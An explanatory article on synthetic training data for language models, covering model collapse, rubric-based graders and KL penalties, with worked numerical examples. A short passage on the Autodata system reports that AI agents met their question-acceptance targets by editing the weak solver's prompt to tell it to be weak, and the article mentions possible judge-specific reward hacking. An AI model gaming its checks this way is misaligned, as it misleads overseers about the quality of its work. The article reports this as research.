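# Keeping synthetic language-model training data realistic: rubric graders, KL penalties and their limits

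## What is synthetic training data, and how can it drift from reality?

Synthetic data is training text that a language model has written or rewritten. Developers use it to train the same model or another one, usually together with organic data, which is text written by people. In *Lecture 7* of a course on training methods, Lambert counts any training data that an AI model generated even in part, from a tidied-up web page to an encyclopedia entry on a town that never existed. Most synthetic text is fluent, but it can still depart from the facts or from the variety and proportions of real text. It drifts as it departs further from them.

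### How a language model learns from text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next in real text more probable. This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true, so if most pages that mention a battle give the wrong year, the model learns to predict the wrong year.

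Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large corpus. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, selected set of examples. If those examples pair requests with good responses, it produces an instruction-tuned model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own outputs, a reward function scores them, and each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so no example answers are needed.

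NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model that went through all of these stages. NVIDIA pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens, choosing the first 15 trillion for breadth and the last 5 trillion for quality, then used fine-tuning and RL to train it on reasoning, coding and chat tasks. NVIDIA published the base model and the finished model separately. The pretraining corpus already included synthetic text. The model that writes such text is called the generator, and the model that trains on it is called the student, though one model can be both.

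### Four kinds of synthetic data

What separates one kind of synthetic data from another, for present purposes, is how tightly a source document constrains the text.

Rephrased web pages are the synthetic data most closely tied to real text, because their content comes from existing pages. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and prompted a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite them in clear, well-structured English like that of Wikipedia.

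Writing questions and answers from a document gives the generator more freedom than paraphrasing it. NVIDIA extracted factual statements from Wikipedia articles, then gave a model each statement with its context and had it write a short-answer or multiple-choice question. The output can still be checked against the source, but the generator chooses what to ask and can produce a wrong answer, whereas a paraphrase would have stayed close to the original sentence.

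Text written from a topic prompt has no source document behind it. Kang and colleagues also produced "textbooks" this way, sampling keywords from Common Crawl and asking for chapters with definitions, examples and exercises. Any facts in those chapters came from the generator's parameters. Datology AI's *BeyondWeb* calls this approach generator-driven and lists its risks as limited diversity, gaps in coverage and hallucinated content, meaning invented material presented as fact. Datology sells data curation built on rephrasing, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the experiments of Kang and colleagues are consistent with its assessment.

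Finally, some documents describe an invented or desired state of affairs. A mild example is a set of legal exercises that NVIDIA assembled from templates, with random names, US states and causes of action. The lawsuits are invented, but a student can use them to practise a real rule about which courts may hear a case. A stronger example is a developer who wants a student to hold a certain belief or have a certain character, and has a generator write news reports and essays in which that is already so. This text is meant to match the developer's specification, so checking it against the present world may miss its purpose, although its background details can still be right or wrong.

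### Why developers use it

The most obvious reason to use synthetic data is that demand for training text is outgrowing the supply of good human writing, as Yu and Xiong (2026) describe in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. Repeating the same corpus helps for only about four passes. In Yu and Xiong's tests, with models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters, adding rewritten versions of a small corpus was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much unique text as repetition alone in the main comparisons.

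Rewriting can also speed up learning. Kang and colleagues found that, at the larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached a given prediction error five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. Synthetic data can also fill a particular gap. NVIDIA added the Wikipedia questions during the last 100 billion tokens of training a smaller model, which raised the model's score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 40.24 to 50.16.

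Cost is another reason to use synthetic data. Lambert estimates that having a human judge which response is better costs one to ten dollars or more per prompt, while having a model do it costs under a cent. The generator doesn't have to be large, either. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared generators of different sizes by training a student model on the output of each, and with most prompts found no benefit beyond about one billion parameters. The study measured benefit by the student's benchmark scores, which are weak evidence of how accurate each generator's text was.

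Developers now generate trillions of tokens of synthetic training data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports 2.1 trillion new tokens from applying five rephrasing prompts to one quality tier of Common Crawl. For the model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Datology generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text, for a mix of 20 trillion. These figures count tokens generated, and the share a model sees in training may differ. No group of people could read more than a small fraction of this material before a model trains on it.

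### Four meanings of "realistic"

"Realistic" synthetic data can mean any of four things. The text can be true, meaning its claims are accurate. It can be faithful, meaning the source document supports every claim. It can be plausible, meaning a reader or a model would take it for real text. Or a whole collection can be distributed like real text, with topics, styles and errors in similar proportions and rare items still present.

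One web page in Yu and Xiong's data places the origin of the Delphi method, a technique for pooling expert opinion, in the American military domain of the 1950s and 1960s. Suppose a generator rewrites this as "The Delphi method grew out of American military research in the 1930s." The sentence is plausible, since little in its wording would make a casual reader doubt it, but it is false and unfaithful to the page. If the page itself had misprinted the date as the 1930s, the same sentence would be faithful but still false. If the generator had instead written that the method came from the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, the sentence would be true but unfaithful, because the passage does not name RAND.

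The fourth sense depends on the whole collection, so we can't judge it from this sentence. Ten thousand rewritten pages might all be accurate and yet all open with a definition followed by a date. The collection would then look unlike the web, where people also begin with complaints, jokes and half-finished thoughts.

Measurements also show that synthetic text can have some of these properties and lack others. Yu and Xiong had a one-billion-parameter model turn 1,000 organic documents into question-and-answer and similar formats. Only 34.8% of the outputs were faithful, and 57.0% gave a wrong or unsupported answer. After RL with rewards for quality, faithfulness and usefulness to the student, 96.1% passed. That figure overstates the improvement, because the judge that measured faithfulness had also supplied the reward. The improvement was much smaller on a separate check of how well the names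 of people, places and organisations matched the source. The share of texts scoring above 80% on that check was 62% for the untrained generator and 76% for the trained one.

When Yu and Xiong used RL to improve rephrased text but left out the faithfulness reward, the rewrites drifted further from their source pages. Average similarity between a page and its rewrite fell from 0.68 before RL to 0.52 after it, on a scale where higher is closer.

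To test distribution, they sorted 500 pages and their rewrites into eight clusters by meaning. The untrained generator's rewrites fell in the same cluster as the original page 42.2% of the time, and the fully trained generator's did so 99.2% of the time. The rewrites still differed from organic text in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Organic text has a long tail of high-perplexity documents. The untrained generator's rewrites largely lacked this tail, and even the trained generator's output did not quite match the organic spread.

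### Model collapse

The best-known worry about synthetic data starts with the loss of that tail. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues examined what happens when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output. They called the resulting decline model collapse and divided it into two phases. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variety.

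Part of the mechanism needs no neural network. Imagine a corpus of 1,000 documents in which 100 rare facts appear in one document each, while the other 900 documents cover common facts. Build the next corpus by drawing 1,000 documents at random from this one, with repeats allowed, and then do the same again. In general, if a fact has share *q* of a corpus of *M* documents, the probability that a round misses it altogether is

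(1 − *q*)^*M*.

With *q* = 0.001 and *M* = 1,000 this comes to about 0.37, so on average about 37 of the 100 rare facts disappear in the first round. About 53 are gone after two rounds, 73 after five and 84 after ten. A fact with no documents left cannot come back, because each corpus is drawn only from the one before it. After enough rounds, only one fact remains. Random drawing favours no fact, so each fact's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. Each rare fact here therefore has a 1 − *q*, or 99.9%, chance of eventually being lost. Every document in this example stays true, and the corpus drifts from reality only because facts disappear from it.

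Shumailov and colleagues distinguish the sampling error just described from two other errors that real models add. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, or its training procedure may fail to find the best fit. Either error can make the model produce things that the original data would never have contained.

Their language experiment showed both effects. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it predict the continuation of every passage, and trained the next generation on those predictions. When they kept none of the original data, perplexity on real text worsened by 20 to 28 points, from a starting value of about 34. Keeping a random 10% of the original data in each round left only minor degradation. Later generations produced more of the text to which the first model had assigned high probability, and also a growing tail of text that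 the first model would never have produced. By the ninth generation, one prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

### What the term covers, and how far it applies

The finding was widely repeated as a prediction that AI-written text would ruin future models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, objected that the research did not support such a broad claim, partly because researchers were measuring different things. They found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers. Three concern average error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or growth without limit. One concerns a change in the rate at which extra data improves the model. The other four concern the distribution the model learns: vanishing variety, the loss or blurring of major groupings in the data, the loss of rare cases in the tail,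 and the appearance of hallucinated material.

Whether an experiment shows collapse can depend on how collapse is defined. In one experiment with an image generator, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it reported collapse because they counted any rise in error as collapse. Another team defined collapse as error growing without limit, and read the same graph as evidence against it.

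Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the experimental set-up. Many of the alarming results come from experiments that discard all earlier data after each round and train only on the latest output. In practice, developers still have earlier web data when they train a new model, and when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data, average error does not grow without limit. The resampling model also predicts how long collapse takes. The expected number of rounds until one item takes over is proportional to *D* × *H*, where *D* is the number of documents and *H* is the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of its variety. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that, at the scale of the web, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse.

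That calculation is a good answer to the claim that models will end up producing one thing forever, but a much weaker answer to concerns about losing rare facts. In the corpus of 1,000 documents above, total collapse would take on the order of a thousand rounds, but more than a third of the rare facts disappeared in the first. Schaeffer and colleagues also forecast that some real tail data will be lost, though they leave open how much and how quickly.

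Researchers still disagree about model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues against judging collapse by average error over many imagined runs, since a developer can afford only one. Under its definition, a single run collapses if, as rounds and data grow without limit, the probability that the model's parameters end up at least some fixed distance from the true ones tends to one. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) argues that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. A second position paper, also titled *Position* (2026), presents collapse as a threat to low-resource communities, though it acknowledges work in which models stabilise after some generations. Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry" and attributes it mostly to unfiltered loops in which one model trains on its own output.

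Larger experiments support neither extreme. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models and saw no degradation from rephrased web text. Textbook-style data gave notably higher error on many kinds of text, especially with small data budgets, which is roughly what the collapse papers had predicted. The rephrasing result counts against the view that any synthetic data does harm, because the finding they were testing, that even a small share is harmful, rested on simplified mathematical models and a language model of 124 million parameters. But their own models had at most 3 billion parameters and went through only one round of synthetic training, so the experiment cannot show what many rounds would do. The results do suggest that whether synthetic text is tied to a source matters more than the fact that a model wrote it.

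Developers use graders and KL penalties to limit drift at different points in the process. A grader, usually another language model, scores finished documents against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The developer then discards low-scoring documents or uses the scores as rewards when training the generator. A KL penalty applies while RL is changing the generator. It lowers the reward as the generator's probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model, and it is named after Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. A grader can reject a mistaken sentence about the Delphi method if its rubric and available information expose the mistake. The KL penalty only discourages the generator from writing very differently from the reference model, whether or not that model would write accurately about the 1930s.

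## How does a rubric-based grader score synthetic data?

A rubric-based grader turns a judgement about a text into a number. A developer writes the rubric's criteria or has a language model write them. A judge model receives the text and the rubric, sometimes with a source document or a reference answer, and gives a verdict on each criterion. A short program combines the verdicts into a score. The developer can use the score to filter documents, choose between drafts, or reward the generator.

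Many experiments on this procedure trained models to answer questions rather than write training documents. The grading works the same way in both cases, but a result about medical answers is only indirect evidence about encyclopedia articles.

### From verdicts to a total

The usual total is a weighted average. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute it as

*r* = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ),

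where *c*ⱼ is 1 if the text meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight keeps every score between 0 and 1, so a text graded on seven criteria is comparable with one graded on twenty. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, use the same average but allow partial credit on each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. That version did best overall in their tests, though it conceals how the judge traded one criterion against another.

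Gunjal and colleagues phrase criteria about faults positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so that a text earns credit for not having the fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same conversion on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. All scores rose because the models already avoided most of the listed faults. A text can therefore earn a fair part of its total score by avoiding mistakes the model was unlikely to make.

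Splitting a judgement into criteria also averages out some of the judge's noise. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the errors on different criteria are independent and have the same variance *τ*², the variance of the total is *τ*² / *M*, where

*M* = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

With equal weights, *M* is the number of criteria, so ten criteria cut the variance to a tenth. This assumes that the errors on different criteria are independent. A judge biased toward confident prose may score several criteria too generously at once, and averaging won't remove that bias.

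### How a good total can hide a false date

Take the web page on the Delphi method again, which dates the method's origins to the 1950s and 1960s. Suppose a generator turns it into this:

The Delphi method is a way of pooling expert opinion. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone, reads a summary of the others' answers, and then answers again. The method grew out of American military research in the 1930s.

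A judge that has the original page might score it as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how the method works | 3 | met | 3 |
| Makes sense without the original page | 3 | met | 3 |
| Is clear and grammatical | 2 | met | 2 |
| Gives dates that match the page | 2 | not met | 0 |

The document scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8. If the developer keeps everything above 0.7, the document enters the training set with a date that is off by about two decades, even though the judge marked the date as wrong. Doubling the weight on dates lowers the score to 8/12, or 0.67, just below the cutoff. But if the developer then adds two more criteria of weight 2 and the document meets both, its score rises to 12/16, or 0.75, and it passes again.

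A hard gate avoids this. The developer chooses one criterion that every document must meet, then multiplies a document's total score by 1 if it meets that criterion and by 0 if it doesn't. The Delphi document fails the criterion, so it scores 0 however well it reads.

Real rubrics can have the same weakness. Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their rubrics to mark a criterion "essential" if missing it would make a response invalid, but their formula has no gate to reject such a response. One of their rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Recommending about 150 milliequivalents is an essential criterion. In training, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9. An answer that gave the wrong dose but met every other criterion would still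 score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

A gate can discard a good document if the judge wrongly fails it on the gated criterion. In RL, a gate can also remove the training signal. Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL method in which the model writes several drafts for each prompt and learns from how their rewards compare. If every draft fails the gate, they all score 0, and the model can't learn which drafts were better. Bhattarai and colleagues' main argument for partial credit is that most drafts are poor early in training, and a graded total can still rank them. A strict gate is therefore easier to justify when filtering finished text than at the start of RL.

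A total score also hides which kind of failure recurs. In *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) group the criteria from many questions into shared abilities and track which ability is weakest. During RL, they steer some drafts towards that ability and give extra credit to drafts that do better on it. On scientific question answering, this method scored up to 7.43 points higher than the starting model and up to 7.60 points higher than RL without the grouping. It makes a weak ability harder to neglect, but it doesn't reject a draft for one wrong fact.

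### Filtering, choosing between drafts, and training

Filtering puts the least pressure on a grader. Some bad documents get through, but the generator is not adapting to the grader's mistakes.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts is riskier, because it selects for high scores, including mistaken ones. Suppose 1% of drafts have a flaw that the grader wrongly scores very highly. With one draft per document, about 1% of documents have the flaw. With 16 independent drafts, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, and that draft will probably be chosen.

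RL goes further because each update makes high-scoring drafts more likely. A flaw that scores well therefore becomes more common in the next batch, where it can be rewarded again. This can happen even if the generator has no information about the grader. The grader must then accurately score text that training has selected for high scores, which may be quite different from the text its developers tested it on.

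RL also needs many verdicts, which favours cheap judges. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues count 80 judge calls for each training prompt, from 16 drafts in each of five passes, or about a million calls for their 12,519 medical prompts. They used GPT-4o-mini for these calls and kept the stronger GPT-5.4 for the final evaluation.

Rezaei and colleagues propose training with the rubric but without a judge. They put the rubric in the prompt of a frozen copy of the model, then train the model, without the rubric in its prompt, to match the copy's next-token probabilities. Across four models, the average gain on medical questions was 6.1 points, against 5.9 for RL with a judge, and on science questions it was 4.9 against 4.5. They treat gaps of under a point as a tie. GPT-5.4 assigned all these scores using rubrics, so they measure how well the answers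 met the criteria, not how often physicians or scientists would approve of them.

### One set of criteria for every document

The simplest rubric is a fixed list of criteria. In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 explain why some documents were unusually easy or hard for a language model to predict. They refined the explanations into 13 criteria, including accuracy, coherence, originality, topic focus and consistency of style. GPT-4 then rated 35,700 documents from 1 to 5 on each criterion and gave each document an overall score, at a cost of $13,858. Peng and colleagues then trained DataMan, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to reproduce the ratings, and ran it over 447 billion tokens of existing text, mostly from the web.

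The DataMan paper reports over 95% agreement between GPT-4's ratings and the majority vote of five people, but the comparison covered only 20 documents, ten chosen as clearly good and ten as clearly bad. The DataMan model matched GPT-4's overall score on 81.3% of test documents. Neither figure helps much to predict how GPT-4 or DataMan would rate a well-written page with one wrong date.

Student performance is the stronger evidence. Peng and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter student models on 30 billion tokens selected in different ways, and averaged their scores over ten benchmarks. Random selection gave an average of 44.9, or 46.8 with 50% more data. Documents with the highest overall score gave 49.1, and those with the lowest gave 38.4. Selecting by overall score also beat selecting by any single criterion. However, the grader gave the overall score alongside 13 other ratings, so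 the result doesn't show how well a general rating would work without a rubric.

Selecting for accuracy gave 47.7, below the 48.7 from selecting for consistency of style. These scores don't show that accuracy matters less than style, because DataMan rates accuracy from the document alone, with no source to compare it against, and a wrong date would hardly affect scores on benchmarks of reading and common sense. Two later systems, RePro and SynPro, use DataMan's scores as part of an RL reward, which relies on these ratings far more than filtering does.

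### Criteria written for each prompt

A fixed list of criteria can require a text to be accurate, but it can't specify which facts a text on bicarbonate dosing has to get right. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. They gave it a reference answer to each question and told it to produce 7 to 20 criteria, and the rubrics averaged 7.5. The researchers then used the rubrics as the RL reward for a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

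In one set of experiments they trained on part of HealthBench and tested on 1,000 held-out conversations. The reward was the main difference between most of the runs:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Single 1–10 rating | 23.9% |
| Single 1–10 rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
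| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The rubric and the reference answer each added about eight points when used alone, and using both added twelve. So a rubric helps, but a good part of the gain depends on giving the grading process information about the right answer. A fixed list of four general criteria (correct, complete, concise and helpful) did worse than rubrics written for each question.

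The weights mattered little. In a separate comparison, the full rubrics scored 37.2%, and rubrics without the importance labels scored 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, which suggests that the less important criteria were useful.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested the judges directly. They took 3,027 answers that clinicians had approved, had a model make each one worse, and checked whether a judge scored the approved version higher. Rubrics made judges of every size more accurate, and the smallest judges gained most. This test comes closer to measuring agreement with people, although telling a good answer from a deliberately damaged one may be easier than choosing between two natural drafts.

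GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward and graded the main HealthBench comparison, which weakens the finding that rubrics beat single ratings there by up to 31% in relative terms. The relative gain was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers. The HealthBench gain may be larger partly because the trained model learned what GPT-4o-mini scores highly, but the two tests also measure different skills.

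### Criteria from a document that the generator doesn't get

Bhattarai and colleagues used no reference answers and drew their criteria from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents in a US government collection. A large model read each document and wrote questions about it, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. Each criterion lists the elements an answer must contain, the terms to expect and a way to check them. During RL, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model received only the question, while a smaller judge received the question, the answer, the rubric and the passage.

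Like an examiner with an answer key, a judge with the Delphi page could mark down "the 1930s" without revealing the right decade. The generator could not copy from the page, so anything it got right would have to come from its own parameters. The grading also depends on the page being accurate, since a misprint would make a true answer fail a criterion.

On held-out questions, the average rubric score was 26.1% for the starting model, 41.8% after fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs from the same documents, and 71.7% after RL. The same judge model supplied the reward and all three scores, and Bhattarai and colleagues did not compare its scores with those of people or another judge. They acknowledge that they can't rule out that the model learned to write answers that score well only with this particular judge.

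The gains on tests with known answers are smaller but somewhat reassuring. Accuracy rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on the main GPQA set and from 24.2% to 32.3% on its hardest part. GPQA questions have four options, so the starting model did no better than guessing. On two mathematics tests, the gains were 0.9 and 2.8 points. All these results come from a single training run.

### Rubrics learned from their effect on the student

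The rubrics described so far depend on a person's or a model's idea of good text. *OptimSyn* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to write rubrics that produce useful training data. The generator receives these rubrics as instructions, and no judge scores the finished text against them.

For each source document, the rubric writer proposes several rubrics. A large generator follows each one to write a question and answer, and Fan and colleagues estimate how much that pair would help the student. They do this by comparing two directions in the space of the student's parameters: the direction in which a training step on the new pair would move them, and the direction that would reduce the student's error on a set of validation questions. The more closely the two align, the higher the pair's influence. The rubric writer's reward is

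*R* = *V* × *I* − *λ*(1 − *V*),

where *I* is the influence, *V* is 1 if the pair passes basic checks and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is a penalty of 0.1. This is a working example of a hard gate. It checks format, triviality and safety, however, and not truth.

Fan and colleagues tested the method on students, starting with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The average of the student's reported scores on six medical benchmarks rose from 45.3% to 53.4%. They also replaced influence with other signals. The student averaged 50.1% with the best of these, which combined ratings of professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness, and 48.5% with one that used a language model's comparisons of text quality.

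The comparison is flawed because the validation questions came from the test split of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that is also one of the six benchmarks. Without MedQA, influence still leads, with 52.3% against 49.7% for the best alternative. Influence is also only an estimate. Across random subsets of 2,000 synthetic pairs, a curve fitted to it explained 57% of the variation in the students' accuracy. It also gives a high score to anything that moves the student towards the validation answers, and a false statement could sometimes do that as well as a true one.

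### Judging whether an item will teach the student

Letting the student attempt an item is a more direct approach than calculating influence using the student's parameters. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta in which an agent directs several models. One model reads a computer science paper and writes a question, a reference answer and a rubric. A weak solver with 4 billion parameters, the model the researchers later train, and a strong solver with 397 billion each answer the question three times. The language model Kimi-K2.6 scores the answers against the rubric.

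The agent accepts a question only if the strong solver scores at least 0.65 on average, the weak solver scores below 0.5 on average, and the gap is at least 20 percentage points. If a question fails, the agent explains why and requests another. An accepted question took 6.59 rounds on average, and 80% of failed rounds failed because the question was too easy.

Legal questions had the opposite problem of being too hard for the weak solver. It averaged 0.159 on questions from ordinary prompting and often scored 0 on nearly every attempt, and a group of zeros gives GRPO little training signal. Most of these questions would have passed the thresholds for computer science, so Kulikov and colleagues gave the judge no fixed thresholds. The judge instead uses the pattern of scores, the gap and the rubric to rate each question's suitability for GRPO as high, medium or low, and either accepts the question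 or suggests a change. It rated 4.8% of the questions from ordinary prompting highly suitable, compared with 52% of those from the full process.

The judge gave those ratings itself, but the trained models' test results support them. Kulikov and colleagues trained the weak solver on 2,800 legal questions of each kind and tested it on PRBench-Legal, a benchmark with rubrics written by experts. With GPT-5 as an independent grader, the weak solver's score rose from 0.280 to 0.377 after training on ordinary questions and to 0.441 after training on the agent's. The untrained strong solver scored 0.404. Kimi-K2.6 gave lower scores but ranked the models in the same order. Training on the agent's questions also gave better results in computer science, 0.632 against 0.500 on the harder test set, but in that experiment Kimi-K2.6 wrote the questions, supplied the reward and graded the test.

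In another experiment, an automatic optimiser rewrote the agent's instructions and raised the share of computer science questions that met a related set of thresholds from 62.1% to 79.6%. Among its changes, it removed negative weights, which had been penalising good answers, and capped every weight at 7 so that no criterion could dominate. That helped to separate strong answers from weak ones, but a developer may want a factual criterion to dominate the score.

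The agents also found ways to meet the target without writing better questions. Some widened the gap by changing the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak. Kulikov and colleagues then restricted what the agents could do, but they describe the problem as only partly solved.

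## How does a KL penalty keep a generator close to its reference model?

If a grader's score is the only reward, RL pushes a generator towards whatever text scores highest. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this is a problem even with a perfect grader, because a generator gets the highest average score by writing the single best text every time. Researchers have seen milder versions of this in translation, summarisation and story generation, where training on reward alone made the output less fluent and less varied.

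A KL penalty counteracts this by tying the generator to the reference model, usually a copy of the generator from before RL began.

### The penalty and the objective

Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the reference model writes text *y*, and *q*(*y*) the probability that the generator does. The KL divergence of the generator from the reference is

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ *q*(*y*) log( *q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*) ),

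where the sum runs over all possible texts. Each term compares how likely the two models are to write a text, and counts the comparison in proportion to how often the generator writes it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the generator is twice as likely as the reference to write every text it produces, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it is never negative.

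With *r*(*y*) as the grader's score, RL with a KL penalty tries to maximise

*J*(*q*) = average of *r*(*y*) over the generator's texts − *β* KL(*q* ‖ *p*).

The weight *β* is the number of points the objective subtracts from the average score for each nat of divergence. At *β* = 0.5, one more nat of divergence improves the objective only if it raises the average score by more than half a point. In practice, the generator works from a prompt, such as a page to rewrite, and developers average the objective over many prompts.

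### The generator that maximises the objective

*Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) works out the best generator in a few lines. Written as a single sum, the objective is

*J*(*q*) = −*β* Σ *q*(*y*) log( *q*(*y*) / [*p*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)] ).

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Call its total *Z*, and divide by *Z* to get a target distribution

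*t*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*.

The objective then becomes

*J*(*q*) = *β* log *Z* − *β* KL(*q* ‖ *t*).

*Z* does not depend on the generator, so training can only improve the objective by reducing the generator's divergence from *t*. The ideal result is a generator that matches *t* exactly, which is the reference model with each text's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/*β*), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

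Suppose the reference model can write only three texts, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The grader gives them 3, 4 and 5 points. C scores well because it is vivid, but it contains an invented fact that the grader did not detect.

| *β* | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 3.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 54% | 33% | 13% | 3.60 | 0.01 |
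| 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% | 4.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% | 4.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 2.30 |

No positive *β* brings C below its original 10%. A text gains share whenever its multiplier exp(*r*/*β*) is above *Z*, the average multiplier over the reference's texts, and the top-scoring text's multiplier is always above that average. A larger *β* only limits how much C gains. C would become rarer than it was only if the grader gave it a lower score. With 2 points instead of 5, its share at *β* = 1 would be about 2.5%.

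The effect of *β* also depends on the scale of the scores. The Delphi document that scored 0.8 despite its wrong date would have scored 1.0 with the right one. That gap multiplies the odds of the correct version over the wrong one by only 1.2 at *β* = 1, but by about 148 at *β* = 0.04. A strong penalty therefore also limits improvements that the grader has judged correctly. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a very weak penalty makes tiny differences decisive. At *β* = 0.001, a lead of 0.01 multiplies a text's odds by about 22,000.

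### The reference as a Bayesian prior

Korbak and colleagues interpret the target as the result of Bayesian inference, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the strength of the evidence for it, then rescales the results to get posterior probabilities. Here the reference model supplies the prior, the grader's score supplies the evidence, and the target is the posterior.

The match with Bayesian updating is exact in some cases. For example, if the reward *r* is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and *β* = 1, then exp(*r*) is that probability, and the target is the reference's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. With a larger *β*, the same score counts as weaker evidence, so a strong penalty gives a modest update, in the terms of *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). The prior is how likely the reference is to write a text,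 which is different from how likely the text's claims are to be true.

The model being trained may not be able to represent the posterior exactly, so RL moves it toward the closest distribution it can represent. Statisticians call this variational inference. Korbak and colleagues value this interpretation because it separates the problem of a bad target from the problem of training that fails to reach the target. The growth of text C comes from a bad target, so better optimisation would only reproduce that growth more accurately.

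They also admit that the Bayesian reading offers little help in choosing *β*. It doesn't explain why average reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in experiments by Bai and colleagues, either.

### Filtering has a KL cost too

A developer can also reach a posterior by filtering the reference model's own texts. This leaves the model unchanged, but the kept texts differ from its usual output by a definite amount. If the filter accepts a share *a* of texts, each accepted text becomes 1/*a* times as common. The log ratio is the same for all of them, so

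KL(kept texts ‖ reference) = −log *a*.

Keeping half the texts gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, keeping 10% gives about 2.3, and keeping 1% gives about 4.6. In the three-text example, a filter that accepted only C would keep 10% of texts and give the 2.3 nats reached in the last row of the table. A filter that removed only false texts would also increase the KL divergence, so a low divergence is not in itself a sign of quality.

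*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that filtering the reference model's texts gives the closest distribution to the reference that contains only accepted texts. This is because filtering keeps the accepted texts in their original proportions. If the reward is 1 for an accepted text and 0 for a rejected one, the RL target approaches this filtered distribution as *β* shrinks towards zero.

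At any positive *β*, the RL target includes some texts that fail the check, and their share depends on the reference model. To reach 90% acceptance, *β* has to be about 0.23 if the reference passes the check 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. At 0.23, the second reference would reach almost 99%. Dymetman suggests choosing the acceptance rate first and calculating *β* from it, since the same *β* can produce quite different acceptance rates with different reference models.

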